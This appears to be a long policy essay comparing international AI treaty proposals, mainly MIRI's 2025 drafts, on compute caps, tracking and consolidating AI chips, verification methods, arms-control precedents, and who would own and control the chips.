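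But a budget for each chip does not cap the size of a training run, because a thousand chips with that budget could still perform 10²⁴ operations between them. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that a developer could divide a large run into small pieces, and suggest limiting how many chips can work together. They also report that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models over links about a hundred times slower than developers used to need, so such limits may soon become much less effective.

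Chips that companies already own are the hardest to control. Chipmakers could add the licence by updating the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues think this could be done within a year, but a skilled owner could tamper with the firmware. A sealed security device attached to the chip would be much harder to defeat, but would need several years of research. Either change would require someone to persuade the owner to accept it, or to find the chip and install it.

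### MIRI's case for gathering the chips

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. Under the treaty, states would ban AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP and, within 120 days, gather every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. The chip limit is twice the size the book called clearly safe.

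Like Yudkowsky's article in TIME, this text calls for chip tracking and the use of force, with force as a last resort. Yudkowsky wanted all large clusters shut down, but this text would let owners go on running existing models under supervision. They would have to switch chips off only where inspectors could not otherwise be sure what the chips were doing.

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published a revised text on 18 November 2025. They kept the cap and the consolidation but put the United States and China in charge. They described how governments could begin with smaller steps and build up to the full agreement. The September drafters had advised against smaller steps because they thought the danger was already too great.

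In the November text, Scher and colleagues also argue that registering new chips as they leave the factory would not be enough, and that authorities would need to track down old ones too. Even if rapid production soon makes old chips a small share of the total, they argue, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. If a government hid one in a thousand of the world's 15 million or so H100-equivalents and connected them well, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half at half speed.

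They also doubt that states would hand over their chips voluntarily, or believe each other if they did, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Their last reason counts against any plan that depends on modifying chips remotely, because inspectors cannot verify how a chip is used without knowing where it is, and an owner can decline to install a firmware update. A plan to retrofit old chips therefore needs someone to find them first, even if the plan omits this step. Al Ramiah and colleagues provide for audits and surprise visits to look for hidden chips, but their register records chips only as they leave the factory, so it would have no entry for those sold before it began.

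These are good reasons for finding out where chips are, but weaker reasons for moving them, because an inspector can visit a chip anywhere. The main reason to move them is that an agency with a limited staff can watch a few hundred buildings much better than many thousands.

Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter plan, in which governments would dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke such a treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. If the chips remain, breakout could be quick. They accepted this risk to make the treaty easier to agree to and to let people keep using existing AI, but concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

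The table shows how far each plan uses the three designs.

| Plan | Cap on training size | Tracking of chips | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Indefinite ban on large runs | Yes | No: large clusters shut down |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP, with one laboratory exempt | Chip directory | No |
| Miotti, November 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | States report large concentrations | No |
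| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Training size as the preferred measure | Not in its summary | Not in its summary |
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | No fixed cap: audits above a threshold | Sales, shipments and cloud customers | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, June 2025 | Yes, with 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible start | Every new chip, from the factory onwards | No |
| September 2025 draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing and new chips | Yes |
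| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing and new chips | Yes |

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP appears in proposals from 2023 to 2025, but it became more permissive in that time. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer in November 2025 could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ two years earlier, a number close to the scale of GPT-4. Miotti's treaty provides for yearly conferences at which states could lower the figure. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods, which none of the earlier treaty texts did.

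### Disagreements among the advocates

MIRI's team announced the November draft on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *New Report*, and the discussion turned to how a halt would end. Some critics preferred a rival proposal called Plan A. They feared that AI might advance suddenly after a thirty-year pause, and thought a smoother rise in capability would be safer. They also complained that the treaty had no exit plan. One participant answered that the treaty creates a body that can change the rules, and that governments able to choose the pace could still choose a slow one later. This reply assumes the governments would still be in control after thirty years.

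In 2026, some campaigners wanted the United States to ban the construction of new data centers. Leahy and Alfour rejected this on behalf of ControlAI in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They argue that companies would put their money into better algorithms to run in their existing data centers, or build abroad. As an example of how much algorithms matter, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have originally cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

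They also call a national ban unilateral disarmament, because data centers have military, scientific and economic uses and China would have no reason to follow. Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence itself. They class computing power as a "precursor" that governments should regulate and monitor under agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined.

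MIRI's drafters agree with much of this, and they also expect that better algorithms would make controls on hardware alone ineffective. Leahy and Alfour's plan would still require information about data centers, because their suggested penalties include export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain size.

Advocates of a pause differ more over what the law should forbid. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave a very large training run lawful until someone showed that it would produce a superintelligence, which nobody can reliably predict. If the law instead banned every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would only need to count operations, but governments would have to give up many models that would probably have been harmless.

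## How would the chips be found, gathered and monitored?

To count the operations in a training run, inspectors must first know where the chips are. In a March 2026 summary of its verification research, MIRI lists three things governments would want to know about each other: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, governments would find the existing chips, gather them into declared buildings, track new ones from the factory onwards, and check what all of them are used for.

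### Why the limit is 16 chips

The drafters would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and supervision for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could carry out a run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. If a model already exists when the treaty takes effect, nobody could train it further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications.

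The limit on unmonitored chips depends on how quickly a small cluster could reach these thresholds. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers that the draft uses to rate it. If a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and the chips do useful work half the time, each chip averages its rated 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen chips would then average about 15.8 quadrillion, enough to perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double.

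Scher and colleagues think that models trained on 16 chips in a realistic time would probably pose little risk, if governments also restrict research into better methods. The 16-chip limit protects less well against illegally retraining older models, because 16 chips could perform 10²³ operations in about 73 days.

A set of chips above the capacity limit counts as a covered cluster if the chips are in the same place, work together on a task, or exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would put the owner over it.

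People with fewer chips may keep them where they are, as long as they do not link them into a larger cluster or move them to avoid monitoring. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but would not register every chip. The drafters expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have listed the clusters.

### Finding the chips that already exist

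Each government would have to find the clusters on its own territory, and other governments would have to check that it had searched properly and was not hiding any. The two tasks require different methods.

A government can order owners within its borders to report their clusters and punish those who don't. It can then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company bought 400 chips and reports 300, investigators can ask what happened to the other 100. They can also interview the technicians who build and cool data centers, or send undercover officers to buy and sell chips on the black market. Scher and colleagues also suggest rewards, including cheap electricity for owners who bring their chips in and payment for broken ones.

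Foreign inspectors would have less power to search and more reason to be suspicious. They could check samples of the sales records and interview some of the same people. Satellites can show large buildings, electrical substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants also use a lot of power, so the drafters suggest visiting them to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 study, groups such methods by how much they require from the suspected country. Satellites need little or no co-operation, visits need permission, and some methods need special rules about hardware.

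Whistleblowers may be the best source on a secret government project, because such a project takes many people to build. The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. It does not promise them money. Scher and colleagues mention that option but warn that some governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their own government.

The table gives the drafters' timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring and their opinion of how hard clusters of each size would be to find. The training times assume 8-bit numbers and chips that do useful work half the time.

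| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring | Drafters' judgement on finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
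| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

Inspectors would go to the largest sites first, because those could finish a prohibited run within hours. For smaller clusters, each deadline falls at or shortly before the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run started on the first day.

The estimates in the last column are opinion, since nobody has tested them by searching a country for chips. The notes to the September 2025 draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the same estimates in almost the same words, so they are not independent support. But electricity use gives some reason to believe the estimates. Scher and colleagues say an H100 uses 700 watts, not counting the cooling and other equipment around it. At that rate, a hundred thousand draw 70 megawatts, which requires large transmission lines, while a thousand draw 0.7 megawatts, as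 much as many ordinary commercial buildings.

Smuggled chips are a problem at any size, because official sales records do not show where they ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate of about 140,000 advanced chips for 2024 alone. The Chinese government could presumably find the smuggled chips that are in ordinary data centers, but American officials would have trouble checking its figures.

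### Which chips would move

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must gather its covered clusters into declared facilities. It must also give a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency that would run the treaty from day to day. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where these exist. States must update it at least every 90 days.

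The 120-day deadline does not match the timetable in the draft's appendix, which allows two years to bring clusters of between 16 and 100 chips under monitoring. Perhaps the 120 days are for owners who come forward and the two years are for finding the rest, but the treaty text does not make that distinction.

Most large data centers would stay where they are. The government could turn a site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility by adding cameras, tamper-proof equipment and better physical security. If nobody could secure the site, its chips would have to move. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would all have to move into a manageable number of secure buildings, but their owners could keep using them over a network, much as cloud customers use rented chips. The draft sets no general rule for sites between 1,000 and 10,000. The CTB could ask a state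 with more sites than inspectors could watch to gather its chips into fewer places. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

Scher and colleagues expect to cover most of the world's chips quickly, because a small number of sites hold most of them. They base this projection on a curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers. Moving the small clusters could take longer than 120 days if there isn't enough room for them. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare buildings, train inspectors and start tracking the larger clusters before the treaty takes effect.

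Once a chip is registered, its owner must give at least 14 days' notice before moving it, even within the same country. The CTB must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, the owner may move the chip first but must report the move as soon as possible. A broken chip counts as a working one until the CTB certifies its destruction, and nobody may sell its parts without permission. Otherwise, an owner could declare chips broken, repair them and use them elsewhere.

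After these deadlines, any cluster above the limit and outside a declared facility would be a violation, whatever its owner used it for. Its existence would be the kind of danger signal that Barnard, Oppenheimer and their colleagues wanted in 1946. Chips inside declared facilities would give no such signal, because keeping them there would be lawful. Inspectors would still have to find out what those chips were being used for.

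### Tracking new chips from the factory

The CTB would monitor new AI chips from the manufacture of their parts through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until someone installs them in a declared facility. An AI chip consists of a logic chip, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic chip from waiting. Different companies often make these parts. If the CTB could not monitor a factory, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

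Inspectors would have few factories to watch. TSMC makes most of the logic chips, and according to Scher and colleagues two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. The same factories make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two apart because AI chips have far more of this memory, as well as special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. The drafters acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more places to watch.

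Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, with the CTB tracking each sale. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking machines. The rules for these machines are stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer, even after its government has left the treaty. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy the chips or the machines, but they could still rent monitored chips over the internet.

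### Checking what the chips do

A developer who plans a training run in the supervised range must first send the CTB an estimate of the run's size and give CTB staff access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the CTB may ask for copies of the unfinished model, and it may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as training medical software or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

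These rules are of little use if a developer can train a model secretly. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of every declared cluster, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and the CTB would repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how some of these checks could work together. Suppose an operator says its chips spent the week answering questions with an old chatbot. Inspectors choose a sample of the questions and rerun the chatbot on computers they trust. If the answers match, that part of the declaration is probably true. The inspectors then work out how much electricity the declared work should have used and compare this with the meter reading. If the chips used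 much more, the operator may have left some work out of the declaration.

A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. If inspectors fit slow network cables, operators can still use the chips to answer users' questions but cannot train a large model efficiently. Inspectors do not need to read the operator's code, but the method will become less reliable if developers learn to train over slow connections.

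Inspectors would also make sure any cluster the CTB could not check stayed switched off, which would give owners a strong reason to make their chips easy to check.

Some owners will not want foreign inspectors near their computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, says that a method suitable for checking road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and fewer visits at military and intelligence sites. The drafters realise that other members might think this unfair. Fewer visits would also mean less direct inspection at some of the places where a government could most easily hide a project.

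Inspectors would find it harder to judge what people do with finished models. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. The November draft mostly avoids this problem by concentrating on training. Its drafters thought that using the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much.

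### Challenge inspections

The routine checks apply to declared sites. If a member has credible information about prohibited AI work elsewhere, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. During that time other members may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles as they leave.

Both the country that asks for an inspection and the country that receives it must accept the inspectors. The CTB would help them keep lists of approved inspectors, so that they need not argue about names during those 24 hours. Inspectors would pass on only what matters for the treaty and protect the host's other secrets. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit.

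This procedure is better suited to finding chips than to proving how they were used in the past. A government could hardly empty a large data center in a day while others searched departing vehicles, but its staff could delete records quickly. The limit of 20 visits a year might also be too low. The draft does not make clear whether visits to smelters and other heavy users of electricity count towards it. If they do, a large industrial country could reach the limit before inspectors had visited all of its suspicious sites.

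### Could governments verify this today?

Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that copy data passing between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. But they conclude the technical methods will "likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" in research and infrastructure. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

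The working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and had no formal peer review. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it gives some support to MIRI's plans for large data centers but little help with the 16-chip limit.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues also judge that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They propose fitting data centers with special monitoring hardware and building another data center, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

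The Oxford team deliberately chose difficult assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses of AI. If the first assumption is right, monitoring only the largest sites will not be enough, which supports MIRI's decision to include small clusters.

These assessments are not fully independent of MIRI or of each other. Aaron Scher is a co-author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's paper.

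Monitoring under MIRI's draft could start in less than five years because it relies less on technology. Inspectors would be on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. But if Harack and colleagues are right about the present state of verification, owners might have to keep many chips switched off until the instruments were ready, and people would lose some of the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve.

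### Why not monitor the chips where they are?

Scher and colleagues regard consolidation as the only workable choice for now, apart from destroying the existing chips, because the security of current chips is too weak to resist a determined government. They accept that few owners would need to move their chips if governments could monitor each one remotely.

Some of the necessary features already exist in simple forms. A chip can stop software from starting without an approved signature, and can keep data encrypted while working on it. Engineers could build on these features to make the chip record what it does, so that an inspector could later check the record without seeing the owner's data. Baker and colleagues think such features could leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But each side would have to trust the company that made the chip, and owners might have to replace chips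 that were not secure enough.

The MIRI draft would also let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any monitoring device that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through it.

A 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that chips secure enough for an international agreement would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months. The estimate assumes that a government might try to cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. More than a year later, MIRI's drafters knew of no significant progress and thought development would still take the full two to five years. Factories would then need more time to produce the new chips. The drafters hope that engineers could instead adapt old chips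 in one or two years, if governments already knew where those chips were.

American politicians have discussed location checks more than any other part of this technology. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;*, an article from May 2025, explains the method that some experts prefer. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Satellite navigation would be less reliable, because its signals can be faked and often cannot get through data center walls.

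In March 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill called the Chip Security Act. It would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks for advanced chips and require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By May the Senate had passed a separate bill, which still needed House approval. It would give people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. MIRI left this kind of reward out of its draft.

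The American government was also preparing new export rules. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a plan to let officials visit the sites where the largest buyers install their chips. Small shipments might not need a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented buyers from linking them into clusters. MIRI's limit has a similar purpose, but the export rules would apply only to American exports, and China would learn nothing from them about chips in the United States.

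Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, doubts that location checks would work at all. He argues that smugglers could reroute or disable the signals, while the burden would fall on honest companies. Rerouting is less of a problem for checks that measure how long a chip's reply takes, because a detour slows the reply and makes the chip seem farther away. If someone disables the signal, the chip stops responding, and an official must still go and look for it.

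He also points out that a chip in Singapore might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for someone connected to China. A location check could show that a registered chip had not left the country, but not which of these it was doing. To know whether anyone was using it for training, the treaty's inspectors would still need to be in the building or have monitoring equipment there that both sides trust.

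## Which precedents do the drafters cite?

Scher and colleagues attach a note on precedents to the preamble of their November 2025 draft and to every article except the definitions. The notes list treaties, laws and official practices that resemble their proposals. The NPT or the IAEA appears in the notes to the preamble and ten of the fifteen articles, and the CWC in seven. START I, a 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear weapons, appears in six. The American plans of 1946 for an international atomic authority do not appear in the notes.

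### A ban with a number in it

The drafters modelled their preamble on that of the NPT, which opens with the devastation of a nuclear war and then promises members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. They followed its order of ideas more than its wording. Miotti stayed closer to the NPT's wording in his 2023 compute-cap treaty. The NPT refers to devastation "that would be visited upon all mankind", and Miotti's preamble refers to catastrophic consequences "that would be visited upon all humankind".

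Scher and colleagues think the promise in Article I of the NPT not to spread nuclear weapons is too weak a model for superintelligence, since in their view nobody can be allowed to build it even once. Members of their coalition would therefore also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it from being built in other countries.

The NPT also dealt with a weapon that already existed. The drafters cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for banning something early. Its members may not use or transfer lasers designed to blind people. The drafters acknowledge that its wording does not stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. This is a serious gap in the comparison, because they fear that a developer could create superintelligence by accident.

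For the limits on training, the drafters cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the two superpowers limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a word such as "large". Some developers already train above the drafters' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the drafters also cite treaties that made states give up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. START I required each superpower to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The AI draft is milder than either treaty, since people could keep using models already trained above the limit.

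### Declaring chips and gathering them

The Washington Naval Treaty is also a precedent for the register of chips. Its members gave each other inventories of their large warships, with tonnages, and promised to notify each other when they replaced one. Under START I, the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons plants and forbids certain activities anywhere else, much as the draft would forbid large chip clusters outside declared facilities.

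The drafters cite weaker precedent for consolidation itself. They write that restrictive treaties often consolidate assets to make verification easier, but their example is a START I rule against keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. That rule kept two kinds of rocket apart so that inspectors would not confuse them. It supports the draft's suggestion that owners keep AI chips away from other computers, but it did not require anyone to gather missiles in fewer places.

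Two closer parallels appear in footnotes. In one, on another point, the drafters mention that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites, and later to one. The other is in the September draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, where a footnote to the consolidation article describes the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, Iran confined its uranium enrichment to a single site and stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. The November notes mention the agreement only in connection with the use of force.

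Most of these treaties covered weapons that belonged to governments, whereas companies own most AI chips. Scher and colleagues therefore point to American laws that bound private firms to treaty commitments, such as the 1998 act that applied the CWC to them. They add that the American government could gather chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Eminent domain is the only precedent in the notes that involves a transfer of ownership, and the new owner would be a national government.

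### Watching factories and data centers

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspections at former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could watch the perimeter, weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray it, but they could not enter the factories. Inspectors can learn little about what a chip can do by looking at it, so for chip factories the drafters rely more on the precedent of the IAEA, which checks many kinds of components and materials along a supply chain.

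The drafters have many precedents for export controls. Members of the NPT and the CWC restrict transfers of weapons and of certain materials used to make them. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated limits on sales to communist countries, including sales of semiconductors. More recently, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips.

One model for the continuous monitoring of data centers is the IAEA, which operates more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. American regulators station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present, which shows that private businesses can operate under constant inspection. But cameras and seals can show only that nobody has moved or opened something, not what a chip is calculating,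 and the drafters accept that inspectors would need several methods at once. Their best parallel is START I, under which each side gave the other nearly all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the means to interpret it.

The drafters model challenge inspections and dispute settlement on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but halve its ten-day limit for answering a question about compliance. They find no protection for whistleblowers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or in IAEA safeguards, so they draw on refugee law and on American laws that admitted defectors and Soviet weapons scientists.

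Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, raises a difficulty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The drafters cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in their notes as a precedent for restricting research. The Act ended atomic collaboration with Britain. It also made information about atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material secret by default, even if a private person had discovered it, until a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The drafters also cite its fines and prison sentences for unauthorised disclosure.

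The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the US Atomic Energy Commission, which is easily confused with the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, to which Baruch presented his plan. Unlike his plan, the Act kept atomic secrets from other countries.

Scher and colleagues also cite gentler precedents than the Act. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other governments.

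### What a precedent can prove

The drafters write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". If states once allowed foreign inspectors to weigh lorries outside a missile factory, that is some evidence that they might allow something similar outside a chip factory, but it doesn't show that the inspectors would catch a cheat. The drafters base their case for effectiveness on separate arguments about AI.

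Even the claim about feasibility needs a qualification, because governments accepted these measures one or a few at a time, in different decades and for different technologies, and no government has accepted them all together. Some of the agreements also broke down. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia abandoned it in 2025. North Korea left the NPT, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

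The drafters say they know of no withdrawal clause that goes as far as theirs, which would require a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters or disable them. They also say it would be unprecedented to give an international body an intelligence service that could satisfy every member, so they leave intelligence work to national agencies.

### Do the proposals mention the plans of 1946?

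The table shows which precedents five proposals acknowledge and whether each proposal contains the names Baruch, Acheson, Lilienthal or Atomic Development Authority. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in the last row, is an agreement among governments on export controls.

| Proposal | Main precedents acknowledged | Names from the 1946 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | NPT and IAEA, CWC, START I, INF Treaty and many others | None |
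| September 2025 draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | NPT and IAEA, CWC, Washington Naval Treaty, START I and others | None in the articles and footnotes |
| Miotti, November 2023 | NPT, CWC and Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal of 2023 | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Not searched | Not searched |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, June 2025 | NPT and IAEA, CWC, Wassenaar Arrangement | None in the first four sections |

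The two MIRI drafts should not count as separate evidence. Most of their footnotes are the same, and one of the November notes still refers to an "International Superintelligence Agency", which only the September draft proposes. The drafters evidently carried many of their precedents over from the September draft to the November one.

The drafters may also have known the 1946 plans well but had no reason to cite them. The notes are meant to show that governments have agreed to similar measures or carried them out. The Baruch Plan was rejected and never took effect, so it is poor evidence that a new plan is politically feasible.

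### Writers who do invoke 1946

Scholars writing for other purposes have made more use of the failed plans. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss the 1940s. She reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race. Proposals that would normally have seemed naive received a hearing because of the shock of the bomb, from the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt to the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that people should consider equally bold ideas for AI, but warn against relying too much on a single case.

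Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) go further and, according to Hatz, explicitly revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, while admitting that states would give up a good deal of sovereignty and that no modern institution works this way. They also describe an "NPT+", a model closer to the later treaties, which would limit rather than prevent the spread of advanced AI, set rules on its use, and give others a share of the benefits.

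Hatz observes that more recent work often draws on the NPT, the IAEA and later arms control rather than the 1940s, and the treaty drafts fit this pattern. The November draft cites neither Zaidi and Dafoe nor Emery-Xu and colleagues. It does cite Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's plan for a single laboratory, the proposal most like the Atomic Development Authority, but only among the alternatives the drafters reject.

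### Acknowledged influence and structural likeness

A citation shows which influences an author acknowledges, but the provisions of the two plans may still differ, as the draft's Executive Council illustrates. Scher and colleagues write that it emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". That board belongs to the IAEA and has many member states, whereas the council would begin with only the United States and China. The comparison would better suit the 15-member council of the September draft.

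A provision can also resemble an earlier one that its drafters don't cite. Under the November definitions, the coalition would presume that anyone who developed AI without authorisation and beyond the training limits was trying to create superintelligence, and nobody would have to prove intent. Barnard, Oppenheimer and their colleagues reasoned in much the same way about unauthorised uranium mines in 1946. The text doesn't show whether the drafters took the idea from them, found it in some other law, or worked it out for themselves.

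Someone who borrows from the NPT or the IAEA today may also repeat an argument from either side of the 1940s debate without having read it. The drafters credit the IAEA with encouraging builders to design nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, but the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had already suggested that the Authority choose processes that were easy to audit. Bertrand Goldschmidt found the Soviet proposal that Gromyko presented in 1947 very similar to the NPT.

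By citing these precedents, the MIRI drafters place their drafts among treaties based on prohibition and inspection. Whether the drafts' provisions also fit that group depends on who would own the chips and whose permission the owners would need to use or move them.

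## Who would own the chips, who would hold them and who would inspect them?

Control over an AI chip can be divided into seven rights: title (legal ownership), possession, operation, consent to particular uses, transfer, inspection and destruction. Different parties can hold these rights, as they can with a car. A car's owner can normally keep, drive, sell and scrap it, but a finance company may own the car while a customer drives it, and the law may forbid anyone to drive it until an inspector has passed it.

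The table shows who would hold each right under four arrangements. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946. The Authority's column covers only the dangerous activities that the report reserved for it, except where the column mentions licences. The IAEA column describes the usual arrangement for an NPT member without nuclear weapons. The International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would run the regime in MIRI's September 2025 draft, and the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do so in the November draft.

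| Right | Atomic Development Authority | IAEA safeguards | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The Authority, which could also lease mines | States and firms | Private owners and governments | Private owners and governments |
| Possession | The Authority; licensed users hold leased fuel | States and firms | The owner, or the facility that houses a small cluster | The owner, or the facility that houses a small cluster |
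| Operation | The Authority's staff | States and firms | The owner, on site or over a network | The owner, on site or over a network |
| Consent to use | The Authority licenses safer activities | Not normally needed | ISIA, for medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors, for medium-sized training runs |
| Transfer | The Authority leases out fuel | The state notifies the IAEA of large exports | ISIA authorises sales and may watch any move | The CTB approves every move |
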